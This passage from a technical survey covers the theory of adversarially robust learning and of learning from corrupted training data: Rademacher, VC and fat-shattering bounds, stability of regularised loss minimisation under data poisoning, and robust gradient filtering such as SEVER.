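The growth in the last two rows comes partly from holding R at 1 while d increases. If an input of norm 1 has 10,000 equal features, each is 0.01, a tenth of what the adversary may add. If the features instead have a typical size c that does not depend on d, R is about c√d, and the ratio of ρ to R is 1 + r/c for every d. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the adversary raises the sufficient sample size by 44%. In this case, the sample size that suffices without an adversary also grows with d, because it depends on R².

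Sometimes ρ does not increase with r. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 after the attack, and R bounds the norm of every valid image, then ρ = R for every r. With a Gaussian kernel, every feature vector Φ(x̃) has length 1, so ρ = 1 for every r and every norm. The difficulty with the Gaussian kernel is computational, because finding the worst x̃ for a kernel predictor is generally a non-convex problem. The computable upper bound from the previous section has ρ = 1 + r/b, where b is the kernel width.

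The robust version of squared loss is not Lipschitz over all w, and it has kinks, so the clean theorem for smooth losses does not apply either. Restricting the search to ‖w‖ ≤ B solves the problem. If responses have size at most Y and perturbations are Euclidean, the robust loss is Lipschitz on that ball with ρ = 2(Y + B(R + r))(R + r). With Y = 10 and the other numbers as before, a perturbation radius of r = 0.1 raises the sufficient sample size m by a third from its clean value of 128 million.

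The argument does not require the reachable inputs to form a ball of fixed radius, which matters in the following example. Suppose the adversary can alter an input's nonzero features but cannot add new ones, so it may replace x by any vector of length at most 1 that is zero wherever x is zero. Let every label be +1, let d = 2^m, and let x be a tiny multiple of a random 0–1 vector. The robust hinge loss of w is then 1 plus the length of w restricted to the nonzero features of x. Apart from the added 1, this is the missing-coordinates problem from the first section. Adversarial training without a penalty may therefore put a unit weight on a feature that is zero in every training example, which adds ½ to the expected robust loss, whereas RLM returns w = 0.

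### Rademacher bounds for linear classes

Most published guarantees for adversarial training use Rademacher complexity instead of stability. For a class of functions f and a sample z₁, …, z_m, the Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over independent random signs σᵢ = ±1, of the largest average (1/m)Σσᵢf(zᵢ) that any f in the class achieves. If losses are between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has an expected loss of at most its training average plus twice the complexity plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)). This bound holds for all w at once, so it applies whichever algorithm chose w.

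Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, bound the complexity of the robust margin y w·x − r‖w‖*. If ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖w‖* ≤ M for every w in the class, it is at most

BR/√m + rM/(2√m).

The BR/√m term is the clean complexity. In the other term, the random signs multiply −r‖w‖*, which is the same for every example, so only the average of the m signs matters. That average is typically about 1/√m in size, and a large ‖w‖* increases the total only when the average is negative, which explains the factor ½. For regression, Khim and Loh treat over-prediction and under-prediction separately, which introduces another factor of 2. They conclude that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation.

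Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, reach a similar upper bound for maximum-norm attacks but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. The two papers are consistent, since Khim and Loh leave the dimension d inside M, while Yin and colleagues write it out. They require the weights to satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖w‖_p = (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p) is the p-norm, so p = 1 gives the sum of absolute weights, p = 2 the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ the maximum norm. The extra term is then of order rWd^(1−1/p)/√m, which is rW√d/√m for the Euclidean norm. They also prove a lower bound of the same order and show that the Rademacher complexity under attack is never lower than on clean data.

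Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, complete the picture for every pair of norms. If the adversary may move x by r in the q-norm, the attack adds at most

(rW/(2√m)) · max(1, d^(1−1/p−1/q))

to the clean complexity. The total is also at least this amount divided by √2, so the dimension factor cannot be removed from the complexity. The factor is the largest dual norm ‖w‖* that a weight vector with ‖w‖_p ≤ 1 can have:

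| Limit on the weights | Sum of absolute changes (q = 1) | Euclidean (q = 2) | Maximum norm (q = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d |
| Maximum norm (p = ∞) | 1 | √d | d |

The extra term does not depend on the dimension exactly when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the penalty should use a p between 1 and the index of the dual norm. This allows any p from 1 to 2 against Euclidean attacks, including the usual Euclidean penalty, but only p = 1 against maximum-norm attacks. For other norms, they suggest penalising the dual norm but leave this to future work.

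However, changing the penalty also changes W and the clean complexity. Suppose each document contains 25 words from a dictionary of 100,000, every nonzero feature equals 0.2, and the adversary may change each feature by 0.05. Suppose also that a good w has 25 nonzero weights of size 2, so its Euclidean norm is 10 and its absolute weights sum to 50. A Euclidean limit of 10 gives a clean term of 10/√m and an attack term of 79/√m. A limit of 50 on the sum gives an attack term of only 1.25/√m but a larger clean term of 49/√m, by the standard bound W·max|xⱼ|·√(2 log(2d)/m). The sum limit gives the smaller total here because the good w is sparse. If the good w had the same Euclidean norm spread evenly over the dictionary, its absolute weights would sum to about 3,160. With the sum limit raised to that value, the attack term would be 79/√m again and the clean term would exceed 3,000/√m.

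Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They report that penalising the absolute values of the weights can reduce the gap between training and test robust loss, and that the gap grows with the dimension. Using this penalty means giving up the stability proof, however, because sparse methods such as the lasso are not stable.

### Whether the √d term costs any examples

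Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues prove lower bounds on Rademacher complexity. These bounds do not show that a learner needs more data, and here Rademacher complexity greatly overstates the amount needed. The class of all constant functions with values between 0 and C has Rademacher complexity of order C/√m, yet each constant has the same average on the training set as on the distribution, so the generalisation gap is zero. The adversary's term r‖w‖* is also the same on every example for a given w, and the learner can compute it exactly without any data.

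Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, obtain a bound with no added attack term by using a looser loss. Let ζ be the most the adversary can remove from any margin, which is rB for Euclidean attacks on linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ B. They bound the robust error rate by the training average of max{0, 2 − y w·x/ζ}, plus 2/ζ times the clean complexity, plus a term for the confidence level. With B = 10 and r = 0.1, ζ is 1 and the loss is max{0, 2 − y w·x}, which is the robust hinge loss with r‖w‖ replaced by its largest possible value, 1. For a w of norm 2, the adversary can remove only 0.2, so this loss overstates the reduction in margin fivefold.

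For the hinge loss, a short calculation gives a dimension-free bound without this substitution. Write t = y w·x for the clean margin and b = r‖w‖* for the adversary's reduction. Then

max{0, 1 − t + b} = 1 + b − min{t, 1 + b}.

The term 1 + b does not depend on the example, so it cancels from the difference between expected and training loss. This leaves min{t, 1 + b}, the clean margin capped at 1 + b. Since |t| is at most BR, a cap above BR has no effect, so only caps between 0 and BR matter, however large r and d are. The complexity of the capped margins is at most BR/√m for the margin plus BR/(2√m) for the cap. Doubling this, as in the standard argument, gives an expected gap of at most 3BR/√m.

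A learner that minimises the average robust hinge loss over ‖w‖ ≤ B therefore has expected robust excess risk at most α with 9B²R²/α² examples. With the running numbers, this is 90,000 for every radius, dimension and perturbation norm, even where the stability bound gave 9,680,000. The logistic loss is a weighted average of hinge losses with shifted thresholds, so the same reasoning gives 16B²R²/α², or 160,000 examples. These results assume a hard limit on ‖w‖. For the penalty λ‖w‖², the stability bound with R + r√d still holds, though it may be loose.

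The cancellation does not extend to squared loss. The robust squared loss contains the product 2r‖w‖*|y − w·x|, in which the adversary's term multiplies the absolute residual, which varies between examples. Any error in estimating the average absolute residual is therefore multiplied by 2r‖w‖*.

At least for the hinge and logistic losses, this changes the reason for preferring a small ‖w‖₁ against a maximum-norm adversary. A large ‖w‖₁ hurts because the adversary can reduce every margin by r‖w‖₁, not because the robust loss becomes harder to estimate. Adversarial training already accounts for this reduction, so a separate penalty on ‖w‖₁ is less clearly necessary than the Rademacher bounds suggest.

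### Counting mistakes directly

A guarantee for the 0-1 loss supports the same conclusion. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, study halfspaces, the classifiers that predict the sign of w·x − b₀ for some threshold b₀, with no limit on the weights. Ordinary learning theory measures such a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for halfspaces.

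To include an adversary, Cullina and colleagues count a classifier as right on a labelled example only if it predicts that label at every reachable input. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong. Writing V for it, they show that a number of examples of order

(V log(V/α) + log(1/δ))/α²

is enough for excess robust error at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For halfspaces and any norm-bounded adversary, V is again d + 1, so the radius does not appear in this sample size.

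We can use signed distances to the boundary to show that V cannot exceed d + 1. Let sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b₀)/‖w‖*, so that the classifier is robustly right on example i exactly when sᵢ > r. Take any d + 2 labelled examples. As w and b₀ vary, the vectors (s₁, …, s_{d+2}) stay within a linear space of dimension at most d + 1. Some fixed nonzero vector u is therefore orthogonal to all of them, so Σuᵢsᵢ = 0 for every classifier, and we can choose the sign of u so that Σuᵢ ≥ 0. No classifier can be robustly right on exactly the examples with uᵢ > 0, because then sᵢ > r where uᵢ is positive and sᵢ ≤ r where it is negative, so Σuᵢsᵢ > rΣuᵢ ≥ 0, which contradicts Σuᵢsᵢ = 0.

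If the adversary can move inputs without limit along k independent directions, the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces falls to d + 1 − k, because the adversary can always make a classifier err if it gives any weight to those directions. Halfspaces are a favourable case, but Cullina and colleagues also construct classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

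The bound depends on d even on clean data, because it places no limit on the norm of w. It also assumes a learner that finds the halfspace with the fewest robust mistakes in training. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, object that the 0-1 loss is not convex and is very hard to optimise, and that the result covers only two classes. (Minimising the robust hinge loss is tractable, but it may end far from the fewest robust mistakes, for reasons that belong with the impossibility results.)

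Their own method handles the hinge loss and more than two classes. It treats the attack as a shift of the whole data distribution by at most r in Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance probability mass has to move, and then bounds the loss under the worst such shift. This gives the adversary more freedom than it has, because the worst shift under a limit on average distance may leave most inputs unchanged and move a few of them far. Khim and Loh similarly criticise the distributional approach as conservative whenever a good robust classifier exists.

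### Real-valued functions beyond linear models

For more general classes, early results let the adversary choose from only a few perturbations. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, allow at most k perturbations of each input. For classification with a class of VC dimension V, their sample-size bound is of order (k log k · V + log(1/δ))/α², and they prove corresponding bounds for regression. The classification bound is of little use when the adversary can choose any perturbation in a maximum-norm ball, because the ball contains infinitely many. Even for a linear classifier, where it is enough to check the corners of the ball, k would be 2^d.

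Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, remove the limit on k and allow arbitrary perturbation sets. They measure a class of functions with values in [0, 1] by its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. This is the largest number of points that can be given reference values such that, for every assignment of "above" or "below" to the points, some function in the class is at least γ above or below each reference value, as assigned. They prove that if this dimension is finite at every scale, the class is robustly learnable for losses such as the absolute and squared error.

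Minimising the average robust loss is not enough in this general setting, because training and expected robust loss may not be close for all functions at once. The example with features that an adversary could alter but not add showed the same failure for linear predictors. Attias and Hanneke instead combine many predictors, each built from a small subsample. Each predictor fits most of the training examples, under all their perturbations, to within a tolerance that can differ between examples. The tolerance must vary because a regression function can have a low average loss despite large errors on some points. The final predictor depends on relatively few training examples, so its performance on the rest is evidence of its performance on new data.

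How the predictors are combined determines both the sample size and whether the output stays in the class. Let F be the fat-shattering dimension of the class at a scale proportional to α, and let F* be that of the dual class, in which functions and inputs exchange roles. Taking the median of the predictors requires about FF*/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the median may lie outside the class. Taking their average requires about F³F*/α⁵ examples. If the class is convex, the average is also in it, so this learner is proper, meaning that it outputs a function from the class. For some non-convex classes, no proper learner can succeed, even when the functions take only two values.

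Linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B form a convex class, so the general theorem covers them. By a standard bound, their fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most (BR/γ)², where R now also bounds the norms of inputs reachable by perturbation. The dual class satisfies the same bound. The resulting sample size grows like 1/α⁶ for the median and 1/α¹³ for the average, compared with 1/α² for RLM. The general theorem is more useful for convex classes with no linear parametrisation of bounded norm, such as all non-decreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1]. For a general class F, the fat-shattering dimension of the dual class F* may be exponentially larger than that of F, in which case even the better of the two bounds is very large.

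### The best robust predictor as the benchmark

The excess-risk guarantees above compare the learner with the best robust predictor in the class. Cullina and colleagues note that a stronger adversary can only raise that predictor's risk. The size of this increase depends little on the sample size.

Suppose there are 100 features and every input is x = y·(0.1, …, 0.1), which has norm 1. On clean data, equal weights of 0.1 give every example a margin of 1 and a hinge loss of 0. A maximum-norm adversary with r = 0.1 can move every input to the origin, so the lowest possible robust hinge loss is 1, which w = 0 achieves. With 320,000 examples, adversarial training is guaranteed to come within 0.1 of this minimum on average, but choosing w = 0 attains it without any examples. At r = 0.05, equal weights of 0.2 leave a margin of 1 after the attack, so the best robust hinge loss is 0, but the sufficient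 sample size only falls to 180,000.

A learner can often detect a poor benchmark from the training data, because the Rademacher bounds apply to the robust loss itself as well as to the excess. Khim and Loh's version bounds the robust hinge loss by the clean training loss plus r‖w‖* times the fraction of training examples with positive robust hinge loss, plus terms that shrink like 1/√m. With r = 0.1 in the example above, that fraction is 1 for every w, however much data the learner collects. To predict the lowest achievable robust loss before seeing any data, the learner needs a model of the distribution, from which exact error curves can be derived.

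## Guarantees for regularised loss minimisation on corrupted training data

One corrupted example can ruin a least-squares fit. Suppose that 99 training points lie at (1, 1), one lies at (100, −100), and the learner fits a line y = wx through the origin. The slope would be 1 without the last point, but least squares on all 100 points gives Σxy/Σx² = −9,901/10,099, or about −0.98. Adding a penalty λw² to the average squared loss, with λ = 1, only changes the slope to about −0.97. A larger λ shrinks the slope towards zero but never makes it positive.

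The cause is an unbounded gradient. The derivative of (wx − y)² with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). At w = 1 this is 0 for each good point and 40,000 for the outlier, and the derivatives cancel only when the line passes within about 2 units of the outlier. An adversary can bring the fitted slope as close as it likes to any value by placing the outlier far enough away in a suitable direction.

To bound the gradient, the learner needs both a loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction and inputs of bounded length. The absolute loss |wx − y| is Lipschitz in the prediction, but its derivative in w has size |x|. The outlier therefore contributes a gradient of size 100 against a combined 99 from the good points, and the fitted slope is exactly −1. If the adversary can change only the label, so that the outlier is (1, −100), the absolute loss gives the correct slope of 1, whereas least squares gives −0.01.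 The learner can bound the length by discarding every training example whose input is longer than some R. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, the loss on every remaining example, including the adversary's, is ρ-Lipschitz in w with ρ = LR.

### How far corruption can move the solution

Assume from now on that corrupted examples, like clean ones, have convex ρ-Lipschitz losses. Let S be the clean sample and S′ the sample after an adversary has inspected S and replaced a fraction η of it. Write w = A(S) and v = A(S′) for the two RLM solutions, and t for the distance between them. Both objectives are strongly convex, so

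f_S(v) − f_S(w) ≥ λt² and f_S′(w) − f_S′(v) ≥ λt².

When we add these inequalities, the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on all the examples that the adversary left alone. Each replacement contributes at most 2ρt/m, half from the original example and half from the new one. Therefore 2λt² ≤ 2ρηt, which gives

‖A(S′) − A(S)‖ ≤ ρη/λ.

The loss on a new example then rises by at most ρ²η/λ. Adding this to the clean-data bound gives, for every w* of norm at most B,

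E[L_D(A(S′))] ≤ L_D(w*) + λB² + (ρ²/λ)(η + 2/m).

The best choice of λ is (ρ/B)√(η + 2/m), which bounds the expected excess risk by 2ρB√(η + 2/m). Corruption therefore loosens the bound in the same way as having fewer examples. If 1% of the sample is corrupted (η = 0.01), no amount of data makes the guarantee better than the one for 200 clean examples.

The λ that suits clean data is too small for corrupted data. It shrinks like 1/√m, so the corruption term becomes ρBη√(m/2), which grows with the sample size.

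### A linear cost for linear predictors

For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B, uniform convergence gives a better bound. Let ŵ minimise the average loss on S′ within this limit. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes the difference in average loss between two weight vectors by at most 2ρη times the distance between them, and that distance is at most 2B. Since the average loss of ŵ on the corrupted sample is no higher than that of w*, its average loss on the clean sample is at most 4ρBη above that of w*.

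The clean sample is still a random draw from D, even though the learner never sees it. By the Rademacher bound for linear predictors, the largest amount by which expected loss exceeds average loss on S, over all w in the ball, is at most 2ρB/√m on average. This covers ŵ even though the adversary influenced it. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

2ρB/√m + 4ρBη.

The table compares the two bounds for ρ = 1, B = 10 and m = 80,000.

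| Corrupted fraction η | RLM, stability bound | Norm limit, uniform-convergence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 0.47 |

For the hinge loss, w = 0 always has loss 1, so a bound of 2.00 on the excess is worthless.

The penalty itself is not what causes the square root. Keeping the λt² term from the strong convexity of f_S′ gives

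f_S(v) − f_S(w) ≤ 2ρηt − λt² ≤ ρ²η²/λ.

With λ = ρη/B, the corrupted solution's average loss on the clean sample is therefore at most 2ρBη above that of w*. This bound is linear in η and holds for every convex-Lipschitz problem. The square root appears when the stability proof bounds the loss on new data, because the proof must cover new examples whose loss rises at the full rate ρ over the whole distance ρη/λ, even if no clean training example's loss does so.

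For linear predictors, uniform convergence ensures that the corrupted solution can be far from the clean one only if the two have similar expected loss. Restricting this argument to the neighbourhood of the best penalised solution shows that RLM with linear predictors also has excess risk of order ρB(η + 1/√m), provided λ is of order (ρ/B)(η + 1/√m).

### Whether the square root is necessary

*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) and *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* (Chinot, 2019) prove guarantees for corrupted data under further assumptions. Neither shows that RLM must incur an error of order √η on general convex problems, but the missing-coordinates problem from the first section can be adapted to show this.

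The loss there is the distance between w and x on the visible coordinates. Take ρ = B = 1 and, as before, let x always be the origin and the dimension be so large that some coordinate j is almost certainly invisible throughout the sample. The adversary finds j and replaces ηm examples with the unit vector along j, with only j visible. The loss on the remaining clean examples does not depend on wⱼ, so RLM minimises η|1 − wⱼ| + λwⱼ² and sets wⱼ = min{η/(2λ), 1}. Half of all new examples have coordinate j visible, so the excess risk is min{η/(4λ), ½}.

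A large λ would prevent this, but it causes excess risk on other problems. Suppose x is always the unit vector along the first coordinate, which is visible with probability λ, and nothing else is ever visible. If λ ≤ 1, then even without an adversary, RLM sets w₁ to at most ½ on average, and the excess risk is at least λ/2. For larger λ, making the coordinate always visible gives an excess risk of at least ½. RLM with any λ fixed in advance therefore has excess risk of at least about √(η/8) on one of these two problems, which matches the stability bound up to a constant.

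The same example shows that using the clean-data λ can cause harm. With λ = √(2/m), the adversary pushes wⱼ to 1 once m ≥ 8/η², so at η = 1% a sample of 80,000 is enough for an excess risk of ½. The construction needs a dimension exponential in m and does not apply to linear predictors, which the linear bound above covers.

### From surrogate loss to mistakes

For classification, these bounds on the hinge loss give a rather weak guarantee on the error rate. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that the clean data have margin γ, meaning that some w* of norm 1/γ satisfies y w*·x ≥ 1 on every clean example. Then w* has zero hinge loss on the clean data, and B = 1/γ. With plenty of data, the linear bound limits the error rate on clean test data to about 4η/γ. This guarantees an error rate below ε only if the corrupted fraction η is below εγ/4. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.05, fewer than one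 example in 8,000 can be corrupted.

Talwar credits Ben-David and colleagues with a guarantee of this order for the hinge loss, and reports that Long and Servedio proved no convex surrogate can do better in the worst case. Improving on it therefore requires assumptions about the distribution of the clean inputs.

Talwar's own theorem concerns the learner that minimises the hinge loss over ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ. It depends on how densely the clean data are packed compared with how strongly the corrupted examples can pull in one direction.

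To measure density, choose any direction and project each clean example onto it, reversing the sign for negative examples. The "pancake" around an example z contains the clean examples whose signed projections lie within τ of that of z, where τ is at most γ/2. The dense-pancakes condition requires that, in every direction, the pancakes around all but a fraction β of clean examples contain at least a fraction p of the clean data. To measure the pull, let H be the greatest length that the sum of yx can have over any subset of the corrupted examples. Talwar proves that if

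(1 − η)pγm > 2H,

the learned classifier is right on at least a fraction 1 − β of clean test data.

The proof uses the gradient of the loss at the minimiser w, where the pulls of all the examples must balance. Suppose w misclassifies a clean example z that has a dense pancake. The clean examples in that pancake have signed projections of at most γ/2 in the direction of w, and w has norm at most 1/γ, so their margins are at most ½. They are therefore on the sloping part of the hinge, and each pulls w towards w* with a force of at least γ. No other clean example pulls away from w*, so the clean examples together pull towards w* with a force of at least (1 − η)pγm, which is more than the corrupted examples can offset. This contradicts the balance, so w cannot misclassify z. If w is at the norm limit, only the pulls at right angles to w need to balance, and the same reasoning works with γ replaced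 by √(γ² − τ²), which is at least 0.86γ.

The argument never requires the loss to be small. The hinge loss may be large on many examples while the classifier is nearly perfect on clean data, which explains how Talwar gets past the limit of order εγ.

How much corruption the theorem tolerates depends on what the adversary can change:

- If it can replace whole examples, it can line them all up, so H may be as large as ηm. The tolerated η is of order pγ. This is proportional to the margin, as before, but no longer shrinks with the target error rate.
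- If it can only flip labels, it has to work with the inputs that nature supplied. Suppose these come from a few log-concave distributions (a family that includes Gaussians) with variance about 1/d in every direction. In high dimension such inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, so even a careful choice of labels to flip gives an H of only about ηm/√d, up to a logarithmic factor and a contribution from the means of the distributions.

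Hinge-loss minimisation therefore withstands a constant fraction of flipped labels if the margin is at least C log(1/β)/√d for a large enough constant C. More precisely, if the means have length at most μ, the tolerated fraction is of order min{1/3, γ/(2μ), γ√d/log(γ√d)}. If the labels are flipped at random, the logarithm disappears. Talwar describes a margin of about 1/√d as trivial, because for Gaussian inputs any linear classifier has such a margin on most points. The clean data need a margin only a constant factor wider than this. If a fraction of the clean data violates the margin, those examples can be counted as corrupted and their fraction added to the final error rate.

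The guarantee requires a sample size of order d log(1/γ) + log(1/β), which grows with the dimension. Talwar notes that first projecting the data onto about 1/γ² random directions would remove this dependence, but leaves open whether the ordinary kernel support vector machine has a similar guarantee.

The theorem also limits the choice of λ. A penalised solution minimises the hinge loss among all vectors whose norm is no larger than its own, so Talwar's proof covers it if that norm is at least 1/γ. A learner who raises λ to protect against corruption, following the stability bound, may get a solution with norm below 1/γ, to which the theorem does not apply.

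### When flipped labels defeat the hinge loss

Unregularised hinge-loss minimisation can fail under label noise even on three points on a line. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, place negative examples at 5 and 10 and a positive one at 11, and flip each label with probability 0.3. They minimise the expected hinge loss of wx + b under this noise, so the failure is not due to a small sample. The solution is w = 1/3 and b = −8/3, which puts the boundary at 8 and misclassifies the point at 10.

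The distant point at 5 causes the failure. A boundary between 10 and 11 with a comfortable margin on both sides needs a steep slope, which gives the point at 5 a score of −11. Whenever that point's label flips, its hinge loss is 12. The learner gets a lower average loss by flattening the slope and misclassifying the point at 10. This solution has an average noisy loss of 0.82, while every line that classifies all three points correctly has a loss of at least 0.84. Comparing the possible corner solutions shows, however, that the hinge minimiser classifies all three points correctly as long as the flip probability is below 1/8.

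Squared loss performs well when every label flips with the same probability η < ½. The average label at x is then (1 − 2η)y. Because the least-squares solution is linear in the labels, averaging over the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2η and leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged. The same is true of ridge regression. In a small experiment on iris flowers, Manwani and Sastry found that flipping 30% of labels reduced the accuracy of a support vector machine from 98.7% to 83.7%, but reduced least-squares accuracy only from 92.7% to 90.1%.

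Squared loss is no longer noise-tolerant if the probability of flipping a label varies with x. In Manwani and Sastry's example of 36 points on a circle, flipping the labels of 12 points with probability 0.4 makes least squares misclassify four points.

Hinge-loss minimisation can also fail under this uneven kind of noise, however low the noise level. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, let an adversary choose a separate flip probability for each input, never above some η < ½, so the true linear classifier w* still has the lowest possible error rate. They prove that for every positive η and every scaling of the hinge loss, there is a distribution with inputs uniform on a disc for which the excess error of hinge-loss minimisation stays above some fixed positive amount, no matter how many examples it has.

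The distribution uses a second direction w at an angle to w*. The adversary adds noise only to points on which the two classifiers disagree and to points closer to the boundary of w than to that of w*. A mislabelled point incurs more hinge loss the further it lies from the boundary, so the noise increases the loss of w* more than that of w. As a result, the minimiser of the hinge loss does not point along w*.

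The error can be calculated exactly when the penalty is large. If λ is at least ½ and inputs have length at most 1, every margin is at most 1, so all examples lie on the sloping part of the hinge. The RLM solution is then the average of yx divided by 2λ. Awasthi and colleagues analyse this averaging rule separately. If labels flip with probability 0.1 in two opposite quadrants next to the true boundary and nowhere else, the learned boundary rotates by about 6.3 degrees. For inputs uniform on the disc, this adds 2.8 percentage points to the error rate, and more data does not reduce it.

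Talwar's guarantee is consistent with these results. He points out that an adversary who can flip any labels is at least as powerful as one limited to bounded flip probabilities. The results differ because of how the inputs are distributed. Points spread uniformly over a disc have no margin, so any rotation of the boundary, however small, misclassifies some of them. A small rotation causes no mistakes if no clean points lie near the boundary.

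Talwar's theorem requires a margin wide enough for the clean examples to outweigh the corrupted ones. The three points on a line have a margin, and each carries a third of the data, so every pancake is dense. But the margin is too narrow compared with the distance to the point at 5. At a flip rate of 0.3, the mislabelled copies of that point pull the classifier harder than the clean examples near the boundary do. The requirement is easier to meet in high dimension because flipped examples mostly pull in different directions.

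### Curvature and clean inputs

Regression has no margin, but curvature in the expected loss can help in a similar way. Chinot studies minimisers of convex losses that are L-Lipschitz in the prediction, with or without a norm penalty. An adversary may set a fraction η of the responses to any values, but all inputs remain independent draws from D.

The key assumption is a local Bernstein condition. For predictors f at a certain small distance from the best one, f*, the mean squared difference between their predictions must be at most A times the excess risk of f. In other words, the expected loss must curve upwards around f*. If r is the root-mean-square error in predictions that the method would have without corruption, Chinot proves that with corruption it is of order

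r + ALη.

The excess risk is of the order of this quantity squared, divided by A, so when corruption dominates, it adds only about AL²η². The bound ρ²η²/λ derived above has the same form, with the curvature 1/A in place of λ. Raising λ increases the curvature but also shrinks the solution towards zero, which curvature in the expected loss does not do.

Chinot applies the theorem to the Huber loss, which is ½(wx − y)² for residuals up to a threshold and linear beyond it. In the example with 99 points at (1, 1) and one at (1, −100), a threshold of 1 gives a slope of 98/99, an error of about η. For linear regression with d independent standard Gaussian features, the error is of order √(d/m) + η. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, √(d/m) is 0.1, so up to constants an adversary can corrupt about 1,000 responses before the rate gets worse. The bound still holds if the noise in the clean responses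 follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, as long as the noise is near zero with high enough probability. When only s of the features matter, adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ reduces the √(d/m) term to √(s log(d)/m).

Chinot shows that no method can improve on the order of these rates when r is the best possible rate on clean data. But for the penalised method, the λ in the theorem depends on the number of corrupted responses, which a user rarely knows.

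The restriction to corrupted responses is essential. A Gaussian input has length about √d, but its projection on a fixed direction is usually about 1. An adversary who can write inputs of typical length can therefore align them in one direction and have about √d times as much influence as one who can only change responses. The same factor separates replaced examples from flipped labels in Talwar's theorem. Chinot also proves that, under Huber contamination, the lower bounds on any method's error are the same whether the adversary corrupts both inputs and responses or only responses. The extra damage from corrupted inputs therefore seems to come from how these methods average the loss, and could be avoidable.

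Heavy-tailed inputs cause similar problems without an adversary. Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2019), in *Robust high dimensional learning for Lipschitz and convex losses*, prove error bounds for regularised minimisers on independent data, assuming a local Bernstein condition and subgaussian inputs, meaning that large projections are about as rare as for a Gaussian. With a suitable λ, the root-mean-square prediction error is at most r, where r now depends on the complexity of the predictors near f*, and the excess risk is at most r²/A. These bounds fail with probability exponentially small in r²m, which is much smaller than Markov's inequality gives. The theorem covers the logistic, hinge, Huber and absolute losses and makes no separate assumption about the tails of the responses, which need not have a finite mean.

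Chinot and colleagues state that the same methods perform poorly in general when inputs are heavy-tailed or when outliers affect both inputs and responses. The example at the start of this discussion shows how this can happen, since a single input of 100 outweighed 99 inputs of 1 under the absolute loss. A heavy-tailed distribution produces such inputs, and even a correctly labelled one can dominate the fit if its response is noisy. Discarding long inputs removes the largest influences on the fit, but it also changes the distribution from which the learner estimates w and may remove the most informative inputs. Chinot and colleagues instead replace the average loss with a median of averages over blocks of data, so that a few extreme examples can spoil only a few blocks.

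## Learners designed for corrupted training data and the best achievable rates

Minimising the average loss is risky in high dimension because planted examples can all shift the result in the same direction, even if none of them looks unusual by itself. Other learners replace the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to a coordinated minority of examples.

### Estimating the average gradient

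Fix a weight vector w and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i at w. On clean data, the average of the gᵢ is close to the gradient of the expected loss L_D. Let σ bound the standard deviation of the clean gradients in every direction. A typical clean gradient can be σ√d away from the mean, because each of the d perpendicular directions can contribute as much as σ² to the expected squared distance.

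Suppose the adversary replaces ηm examples so that their gradients all lie at distance σ√d from the clean mean, in the same direction v. The average gradient then moves by about ησ√d, which equals σ when η = 1% and d = 10,000. The planted gradients are no further out than the clean ones, so checking distances would not detect them. They can be detected from the variance along v, to which they add about ησ²d, or 100σ² in this example, while clean data would give at most σ².

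To keep the variance along v near σ², the adversary must place the planted gradients within about σ/√η of the mean, where they move the average by only η · σ/√η = σ√η. Deleting clean examples moves the average by no more than this order, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality any ηm clean gradients contribute at most about σ√η to the average deviation from the mean. An estimator that leaves no direction with excess variance is therefore accurate to order σ√η, regardless of the dimension.

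A filter can enforce this condition. It finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most and gives each example the score ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)², where ḡ is the average gradient. If the average score is below a fixed multiple of σ², the filter stops. Otherwise it draws a random threshold between 0 and the largest score and removes every example scoring at or above it, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. When the average score is too high, the corrupted examples account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones.

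### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a general-purpose learner around this filter. One could filter at every step of gradient descent, but they found that a filter run so often removes few points and costs more than the descent steps themselves. SEVER filters only after fitting:

1. Fit w to the current examples with any ordinary learner, such as ridge regression or a support vector machine.
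2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at w, and score the examples as above.
3. Remove examples with the random threshold and return to step 1. Stop when the filter removes nothing.

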